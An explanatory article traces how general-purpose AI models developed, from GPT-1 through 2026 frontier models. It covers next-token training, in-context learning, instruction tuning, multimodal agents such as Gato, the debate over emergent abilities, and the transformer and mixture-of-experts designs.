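# Why the largest AI systems were built as general models, and how their design shapes their dangers

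## What general and narrow AI systems are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that normally takes human thought, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. For most of the field's history, each system did one such job. Researchers call a system narrow if its makers built and trained it for a single task or a single kind of data. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models.

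Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a narrow system. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, and does so more accurately than the most capable scientists, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). A biologist who also wants a program to plot the shape, or a paragraph about it for a grant application, needs another system, such as Claude Fable 5.2. This is a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day. Anthropic offers it for coding, finance, the sciences and "knowledge work", according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists an even wider range of uses, including operating a computer, browsing the web and cybersecurity.

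The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes narrow from general AI by what people can foresee. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it will only play chess. The range of things a general-purpose model can do is itself uncertain, because the model can handle tasks nobody explicitly trained it for and can learn new ones in use.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling any intelligence "general". It argues that even people are specialists, because evolution fitted us to a small set of tasks, and that the best human chess player is poor at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every environment a computer could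 simulate. No present system is universal, but Claude Fable 5.2 is general in the more limited sense that it can do many kinds of desk work.

### Breadth, capability and autonomy

Calling an AI system "more advanced" conflates at least three properties. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and capability is how well it does them. Autonomy is how long it can act before a person has to step in.

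*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately on breadth and capability to mark stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The capability scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least as good as the median such adult, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The paper rates AlphaFold as a Superhuman narrow system. It rates the ChatGPT of September 2023 as a general system, but only at "Emerging", the lowest level for any AI, which corresponds to an unskilled person. ChatGPT could write a competent short essay, but the rating depends on the level a system reaches on most tasks, and ChatGPT was then weak at mathematics and unreliable on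 facts.

The two sides of the grid are not fully independent, because Morris and colleagues count a task towards breadth only if the system reaches a chosen standard on it. A stricter standard therefore makes every system narrower. They also leave open which tasks belong on the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, credits the grid with making generality explicit but notes that it has no settled procedure for changing its levels or tests. The grid works well for distinguishing AlphaFold from ChatGPT but is much less useful for ranking two frontier models.

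A driverless car is the clearest case of autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) graded four systems on scales from 0 to 5, adapting their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving vehicles. They also graded generality by degree, because they think a simple choice between narrow and general hides too much. A Waymo car got 4 for autonomy, because it chooses its route and avoids obstacles without a driver, and 2 for generality, because everything it does is part of driving. ChatGPT-3.5 got 3 for generality but 2 for autonomy, because a person had to start each task and check the result. These grades are the judgement of two researchers, and some are debatable. For example, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scored higher on autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 even though people had to start and end its games. But any reasonable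 regrading would still rate the car as more autonomous than the chatbot and less general.

Autonomy also differs from the other two because it depends heavily on how people set a system up. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or, with access to a browser and a file system, work through a long job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore expect one model to have very different profiles in different settings. Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" autonomy without determining it. For example, a company may limit a very capable model to giving advice.

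Capability does limit a system's autonomy, though. Aguirre gives the example of a 20-step job in which every step has to go right. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the job only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Small gains in reliability can therefore greatly extend how long a system can usefully run alone.

Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that are broad, highly capable and autonomous all at once, and wants governments to stop companies from building them. Distinguishing these three properties can be useful even to readers who doubt that remedy. A warning about "powerful AI" could refer to a superhuman predictor of protein shapes or to a mediocre chatbot that can send emails, and the two raise different worries.

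### How developers make a general model

AlphaFold and Claude Fable 5.2 are both neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their results depend on adjustable numbers called **parameters**, or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and the values come from training, not from a programmer.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its **loss**, a number that measures how badly the network is predicting. In Aguirre's example, a network names the object in a picture by giving a probability to each possible label. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly so that the correct label would get a higher probability next time, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

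A language model learns from text in the same way. Software first cuts the text into **tokens**, usually words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, the usual loss for that token is −ln *p*. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred, and zero if it was certain. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text. Developers can also cut images and sound into tokens, so one model can handle several media. Models are also priced by the token. Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of 5.2, cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

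**Compute** is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimated that training leading models in early 2025 took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

The first and broadest stage of training is **pretraining**, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. The resulting model is good at continuing a document but not especially good at following a request. **Post-training** turns it into an assistant. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

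Newer models also write a **chain of thought**, which is text produced while working towards an answer. On a hard maths problem, a model may set out one method, find an error, and try another before answering. This approach uses more compute per question and markedly improves results in mathematics, science and programming.

**Agent** has the least settled meaning of these words. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science, the oldest of which includes anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, even a thermostat. In current use, an agent is a model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then continuing. An agent fixing a bug might run the program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again, until the error is gone or somebody stops it.

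### From Deep Blue to the models of late 2026

The early landmark AI systems were all narrow, and none could do another's task. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023), AI overtook people at recognising faces, images and speech between 2014 and 2016, with separate systems for each. AlphaGo beat a leading Go professional, Lee Sedol, in 2016.

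The line of models that led to today's general systems began in June 2018, when OpenAI released GPT-1, a small network for predicting text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were larger but kept the same basic task, and they could do things nobody had specifically trained them to do. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a refined descendant of GPT-3 with a chat interface. It had 100 million users within a few months.

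| Released | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | 117 million | about 10²⁰ |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | not published | not published |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | not published | about 2 × 10²⁵ (outside estimate) |
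| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | not published |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | not published | not published |

In the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, the number of parameters rose about 1,500-fold and the compute more than 3,000-fold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their leading models, so the best figures come from developers who let others download their models' parameters, such as Meta with Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Kimi K3. Parameter counts have also become harder to compare, because models such as Kimi K3 use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token.

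AI models also changed in ways other than size. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model labeled a "reasoning model". It writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The frontier models of autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, both answer questions and work as agents.

Developers continued to build narrow systems alongside general models. The full scientific account of AlphaFold came out in 2021, a year after GPT-3. In *The myth of the monolith*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution, Kerry and Mishra (2025) found that most systems for driving cars or reading medical images were still specialised. They also found that general models were taking over work that businesses used to give to separate systems, such as sorting customers' messages and looking up answers.

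### Why breadth is a puzzle

A student of economics or biology would not have predicted this. As an economy grows, its workers tend to specialise, and larger organisms have more specialised cells. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, use such facts to make a general case for specialisation. A species that can live in many environments has traits suited to each, but never the best combination for any one of them. Firms that fall short in their own market disappear. An AI system has limited parameters and compute, so using more of them for one task leaves less for others.

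They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best for every problem. A method does well on some problems because its built-in assumptions suit them. Training on several tasks at once can even hurt performance if the tasks pull the parameters in different directions. They use AlphaFold as their example of what concentrating on one task achieves, and they think it highly unlikely that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would beat a specialist at either.

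The theorem matters less here than the examples do. It covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern and interest no one, whereas the tasks people want done may have much in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Experiments have to determine how much structure translation, programming and medicine share. But the economic and biological examples are real, as is AlphaFold, and they suggested that the largest training budgets of the 2020s would go into separate systems for translation, programming and diagnosis, each the best of its kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead put the money into single models that do all three, so something must have outweighed the specialist's usual advantage.

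## How one training task produces many skills

The largest AI systems are general partly because one training task, predicting the next token, teaches many skills. Text from the web includes translations, sums, computer programs and medical advice, and a model that predicts all of these well has to pick up some of the skill behind each. A developer therefore doesn't need separate training procedures for a translator and a programmer.

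### Predicting the next token

At each position in a text, GPT-2 gives a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. To generate text, software picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In training, the text already contains the next token, so the software doesn't pick one. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all positions, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

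Take the sentence "The French for cheese is fromage", treating each word as one token. The model is given "The" and has to predict the other five tokens. The probabilities here are invented, but a real training run does the same arithmetic.

| Correct next token | Probability before learning the word | Loss | Probability after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.002 | 6.21 |
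| for | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| cheese | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| fromage | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| **Average** | | **4.65** | | **3.29** |

No amount of training will make "cheese" much easier to predict, since the sentence could have been about any word. But anyone who knows French can predict "fromage", and learning that one word cuts the average loss from 4.65 to 3.29.

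Predicting other texts takes other skills. To get a low loss on what follows "48 + 76 =", the model has to add. If a program stores a customer's address under the name `addr`, later lines have to use the same name, so the model must keep track of what the program has defined. On the last page of a detective novel, the word after "the murderer was" may depend on clues scattered over 200 pages. Nobody has to list these skills in advance or label any data, because the correct answer is the next word in the text. In *Some intuitions about large language models*, Jason Wei calls next-word prediction on large datasets "massively multi-task learning".

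But the loss rewards anything that improves prediction, including shortcuts. A model could predict the culprit in detective novels fairly well by always naming the character the detective suspected least.

### Doing tasks from a prompt

OpenAI tested this idea with GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) observed that a narrow system estimates the probability of an output given an input, whereas a general system must estimate it given both the input and the task. People can state the task in words, such as "translate to French", so the instruction, the English and the French form one piece of text. A model that predicted all text perfectly would therefore also translate perfectly. It was an open question whether a real and very imperfect model could translate at all.

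Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. These pages happened to contain many examples of tasks such as translation. In one, a man complains about the word "perfume" and says the French word, "parfum", sounds better. The researchers then tested the model on standard tasks without training it on any of them.

GPT-2's results were mixed. On a test of questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. It often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. To get a summary of a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:", which internet users write before the short version of a long post. Removing this hint made the summaries clearly worse, but even with it they were barely better than three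 sentences picked at random from the article.

GPT-2's ability to translate was surprising because the researchers had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly one five-hundredth of what comparable translation systems used. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That beat several systems built to translate without paired examples, although the best of them scored 33.5. From English into French, it did slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. It answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and Radford and colleagues called its performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able".

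GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it tasks in three ways: with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one worked example ("one-shot"), or with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it learned from the examples only while processing the prompt and kept nothing afterwards. This is called **in-context learning**. Training on ordinary documents can teach this ability because they contain repeated small tasks, such as the sums on a page or the entries in a bilingual word list. A model that works out the task from the first few entries will predict the rest better.

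Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 by putting a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asking for the original. It solved about 8% of these puzzles from the instruction alone and about 67% after 100 examples. With examples, it also correctly answered all two-digit additions, 80% of three-digit ones and about 10% of five-digit ones. Memorisation explains little of the arithmetic, since a search of the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1. But the researchers left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training.

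Later research found part of the mechanism. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how small language models continue a sequence that has already appeared once in the prompt. The models rely on attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use. Some heads link each token to the one before it, and others use those links to find what followed the current token the first time and copy it. This explains repetition, but nobody has an equally simple account of how a model learns a harder task from a few examples.

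### Making the breadth usable

GPT-3 had only been pretrained, which made it awkward to use. When Brown and colleagues gave it the first sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. They had to put three complete articles in the prompt before it reliably wrote a fourth.

**Instruction tuning**, a short second round of training on examples that pair an instruction with a good response, largely solved this problem. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and used them to tune a model with 137 billion parameters, which they named FLAN. They sorted the datasets into 12 types and, before testing the model on one type, left all datasets of that type out of the tuning. FLAN still beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both got only an instruction.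 A model tuned on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did much worse on unfamiliar tasks.

The effect of tuning also depended on model size. Tuning helped models with 68 billion parameters or more on unfamiliar tasks but harmed those with 8 billion or fewer, perhaps because the 40 or so tuning tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation because one task takes capacity from another, but in this experiment their argument held only for the small models.

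OpenAI's version, InstructGPT, used requests from its own customers. More than half were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which academic datasets mostly lack. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good responses and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt in another set, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly.

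The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT could also follow instructions about code and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the tuning data. GPT-3 could already do these tasks if users worded the prompt carefully, and a few tens of thousands of tuning prompts could hardly have taught so many skills. So most of the skills seem to have come from pretraining, and tuning made them easy to use.

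Tuning also made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, including one of French-to-English translation, until the researchers mixed some of the original next-token training back in.

### Images, sound and robot actions

Tokens can represent more than words. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind used this to train one network, Gato, on 604 tasks. With the same set of parameters, Gato captioned images, chatted, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm.

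Gato's text tokens were whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a word or part of a word. The software cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Button presses in a game were already whole numbers, but the force on a robot's joint had to be converted. The software squeezed it onto a scale from −1 to 1, rounded it to one of 1,024 steps, and numbered the steps from 32,000 to 33,023. An episode of play became one long sequence of alternating observations and actions, with a separator between each observation and the action that followed. Training used the usual loss but counted only text and actions, so Gato never learned to predict images. To use it on a robot, the researchers gave it a recorded demonstration as a prompt, let it produce the next action token by token, and sent the result to the arm.

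Gato got at least halfway from random play to an expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. Most of those experts were narrow AI systems, each trained in a single environment, and Gato learned by imitating recordings of them. Gato reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari reached it in 44. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small, at 1.2 billion parameters, so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger version to do better.

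"A Generalist Agent" also reports tests of whether one kind of data helps with another, using a smaller version of Gato and four tasks left out of its training. Training on all the other data worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart. Training on text and images alone did not help with the pole and made the network worse at a simulated assembly task, but it helped with gathering apples in a 3D world, perhaps because that world looks a little like a photograph. A network with no earlier training did best at an Atari boxing game. A shared format lets one network train on all these kinds of data, but it does not ensure that the tasks have anything useful in common.

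When a new task overlapped with earlier training, the benefit could be large. Gato's original robot data only showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. After further training on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on those demonstrations.

Text and images made up only about 15% of Gato's training mix. Its successors instead start from a large model that already handles text and images, and then add actions. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent that controls robot arms, plays video games and operates apps. The agent picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms 83% of the time, and beat a specialised controller that had access to the simulator's exact data. *OmniActor* (2025) lists several more agents that work both on screens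 and with robots. The same method works for sound, since software can cut a recording into short slices and give each one a token. When a frontier model operates a computer, its clicks and keystrokes are also tokens.

### Uneven skills

Next-token prediction produces many skills, but unevenly. *Embers of autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, argues that people can foresee where language models will succeed and fail by looking at what the task of predicting internet text rewards. Some failures come from how text is split into tokens. GPT-3 could not reverse the letters of a word, even with 100 examples, probably in part because it received words as one or two tokens rather than as separate letters.

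In lecture slides, Wei explains the unevenness by treating a model's overall accuracy as a weighted sum of its accuracy on many tasks, which improve at different rates. Suppose arithmetic makes up 2 in every 1,000 tokens. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 (hopeless) to 0.1 (nearly perfect), its average loss falls by only about 0.006. Overall loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a developer watching that number could easily miss that a model had learned arithmetic.

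### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some skills seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a simple arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the full GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected its design was at fault, but Google's PaLM, a model of similar design with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

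Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose each sum on a test has a five-digit answer, and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, a model with *p* = 0.3 would probably get no points.

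"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes. Giving partial credit for the same answers turned the jump in arithmetic into a smooth rise. Under the strict scoring, but with many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures.

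Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six emergent tasks was improving in models whose scores were still flat. But they pointed out that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run.

More recent experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that could not, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, so scoring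 alone did not create it. As networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they can see a sudden jump even when the chance of success has been rising smoothly.

Baherwani and colleagues found the same pattern within training runs. They tracked ten runs at each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A skill such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models acquired it more reliably and, on average, earlier. Each jump coincided with the model's attention heads learning which parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns into an earlier version of the model, that version gained most of the skill.

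These models are thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and the skills are simple. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says researchers still dispute whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. If the finding also holds for frontier models, their skills will be harder to forecast. A company can't afford to train a frontier model 80 times to see how often a skill appears, so even with a good estimate of the odds, it would be unsure what its one model will be able to do.

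The disagreement is also partly about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use the word for any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have, however gradually it appeared. In that looser sense, GPT-2's ability in French was emergent, and so were most of the abilities that made GPT-3 interesting.

### Breadth added piece by piece

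Developers now choose which skills to train instead of relying on what web text happens to teach. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has led AI teams at Google and Baidu, argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that the first language models became broad by training on public web pages, and that progress got harder once developers had used nearly all of that text. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of relevant data, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks through reinforcement learning. Ng adds that people generalise far more widely than models do from far less text.

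One of Ng's examples, that models struggled to use simple websites reliably, is out of date, since frontier models now operate computers. But that doesn't refute his account of how models gain such skills. If he is right, a frontier model's breadth comes partly from many narrow projects, each with its own data and staff. These projects can still share one network because tax questions and browser sessions both reach it as tokens. A company can therefore add a new skill to the model it already has.

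## Why the transformer could be made so large

Results from Google's smaller FLAN models suggest that one network can hold many skills only if it is large enough. Until 2017, large networks for text were slow to train because most of them had to process each text in order. A group at Google removed that limit with a new architecture, the **transformer**, and nearly all frontier models since have used some version of it.

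### How a transformer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer to translate sentences (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the standard version) whose values come from training. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the later steps would otherwise treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike.

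**Attention** lets each position use information from other positions. The network multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned parameters to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information to look for, the key encodes what kind of information a position has, and the value is the information itself. The network measures how well a query matches a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the numbers in corresponding places and adding up the results.

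Suppose a model has to predict the word after "Maria lost her". The table shows one attention step for "her", using invented numbers and a query of (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| her | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The weights come from softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Here *e*² = 7.39, *e*⁰ = 1 and *e*¹ = 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so "Maria" gets a weight of 7.39/11.11 = 0.67. The output is the weighted sum of the values, 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5) = (7.9, 2.1). Most of it comes from "Maria", so information about the owner is now available at the position where the network must predict what she lost.

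Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* gives one formula for the whole text:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key, which is 4 in the example. Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products. Without the division by √*d*, softmax could put nearly all the weight on one token, leaving almost no signal in training about how to adjust the model's weights.

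A model that predicts text must not use later tokens, since they contain the text it has to predict. The network sets their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Each layer also runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight. With only one, its translations scored 0.9 BLEU points lower than with the best number of heads.

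After attention, a feed-forward block transforms each position's vector separately. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. The network adds the outputs of attention and the feed-forward block to their respective inputs, so a layer adjusts the vector instead of replacing it.

Each layer consists of attention and a feed-forward block, with its own parameters. The 2017 translator had six layers to process the source sentence and six to generate the translation. GPT models keep only the generating half. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each position into next-token probabilities.

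### Computing all positions at once

Most of the networks the transformer replaced were **recurrent**. A recurrent network takes in one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it needs each summary to compute the next. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in order, however many processors are available. Developers can train on several texts at once, but memory limits how many, especially if the texts are long.

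Within a layer, a transformer can process one position without waiting for the result from the position before it. During training the software already has the whole text, so for a 1,000-token text it can compute the queries, keys and values for all 1,000 positions together, and then all the attention weights. One pass also gives 1,000 predictions to learn from. This advantage disappears when the model writes, because each new token depends on the one before.

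Attention also connects distant tokens in a single step. In a recurrent network, information from the first token reaches the thousandth only after 999 updates, any of which may lose some of it.

Attention and feed-forward blocks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which split easily into many simple calculations. Graphics chips (GPUs) suit this work because they do huge numbers of such calculations at the same time. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products to score pairs of tokens partly for this reason. An older method that scored each pair with a small network needed a similar amount of calculation in theory, but ran more slowly because it could not use the highly optimised code for multiplying matrices.

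They trained their models on one machine with eight GPUs. The standard model took 12 hours, and a larger one with 213 million parameters took three and a half days. The table compares them with some of the best earlier systems, including ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
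| Google's recurrent translator | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Recurrent mixture of experts | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, standard | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer beat every earlier system at translating English into German. Its result for French is less certain, because "Attention Is All You Need" reports a score of 41.8 in a table and 41.0 in the text. If the lower score is correct, two ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, still did better. But the best ensemble took about 50 times as much compute to train.

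Vaswani and colleagues estimated these compute figures by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and the typical speed of each chip. This method would give the same figure for a recurrent network that left a chip half idle as for one that kept it busy for the same time. The transformer's lower figure could therefore mean that it learned more from each calculation, or that it fitted more calculations into each hour.

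### Merit or a lucky fit with the chips

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at multiplying matrices, and neural networks were not widely accepted for decades. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs, a kind of chip developed for video games and animation.

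By contrast, hardware may have held back capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Hooker admitted that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But she expected specialised chips to make unusual ideas even more expensive to try. A new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so chipmakers concentrated on models that already had commercial uses.

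*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument of Hooker's essay to the transformer's success, which the essay does not discuss. Chips tuned for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token.

The best evidence that the transformer also needed less compute than earlier designs comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, at several sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2017 gives about 77 times. The comparison counts calculations rather than hours, so idle chips cannot explain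 the gap.

Later improvements to the transformer don't explain why it gains so much from size either. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of them, the transformer needed somewhat more compute but still gained from size at nearly the same rate.

However, the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the comparison left out newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM. The transformer was probably a better design than the recurrent networks of its day, and GPUs then made much larger transformers affordable. It is much harder to say whether the transformer would beat designs that run badly on GPUs, because few people can afford to train those at scale.

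### More parameters without more calculation

The original transformer uses all of each layer's parameters for every token, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times as much calculation per token. A **mixture of experts** lets a model have more parameters without a proportional increase in calculation. It replaces a feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a small network called a router. For each token, the router scores the experts and sends the token's vector only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The next layer has its own experts and its own router, which chooses again for each token.

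*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages, based on a design by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Each of its 23 expert layers has 128 experts with about 10 million parameters each. For each token, the router picks six of these experts, and the token also passes through a shared expert with about 20 million parameters. The expert layers hold 29.8 billion parameters, but each token uses only about (6 × 10 million + 20 million) × 23 = 1.8 billion of them. Including attention and the other parts, the model has about 32 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion per token. Kimi K3 uses a smaller share of its experts, with 16 of the 896 in each layer chosen for each token.

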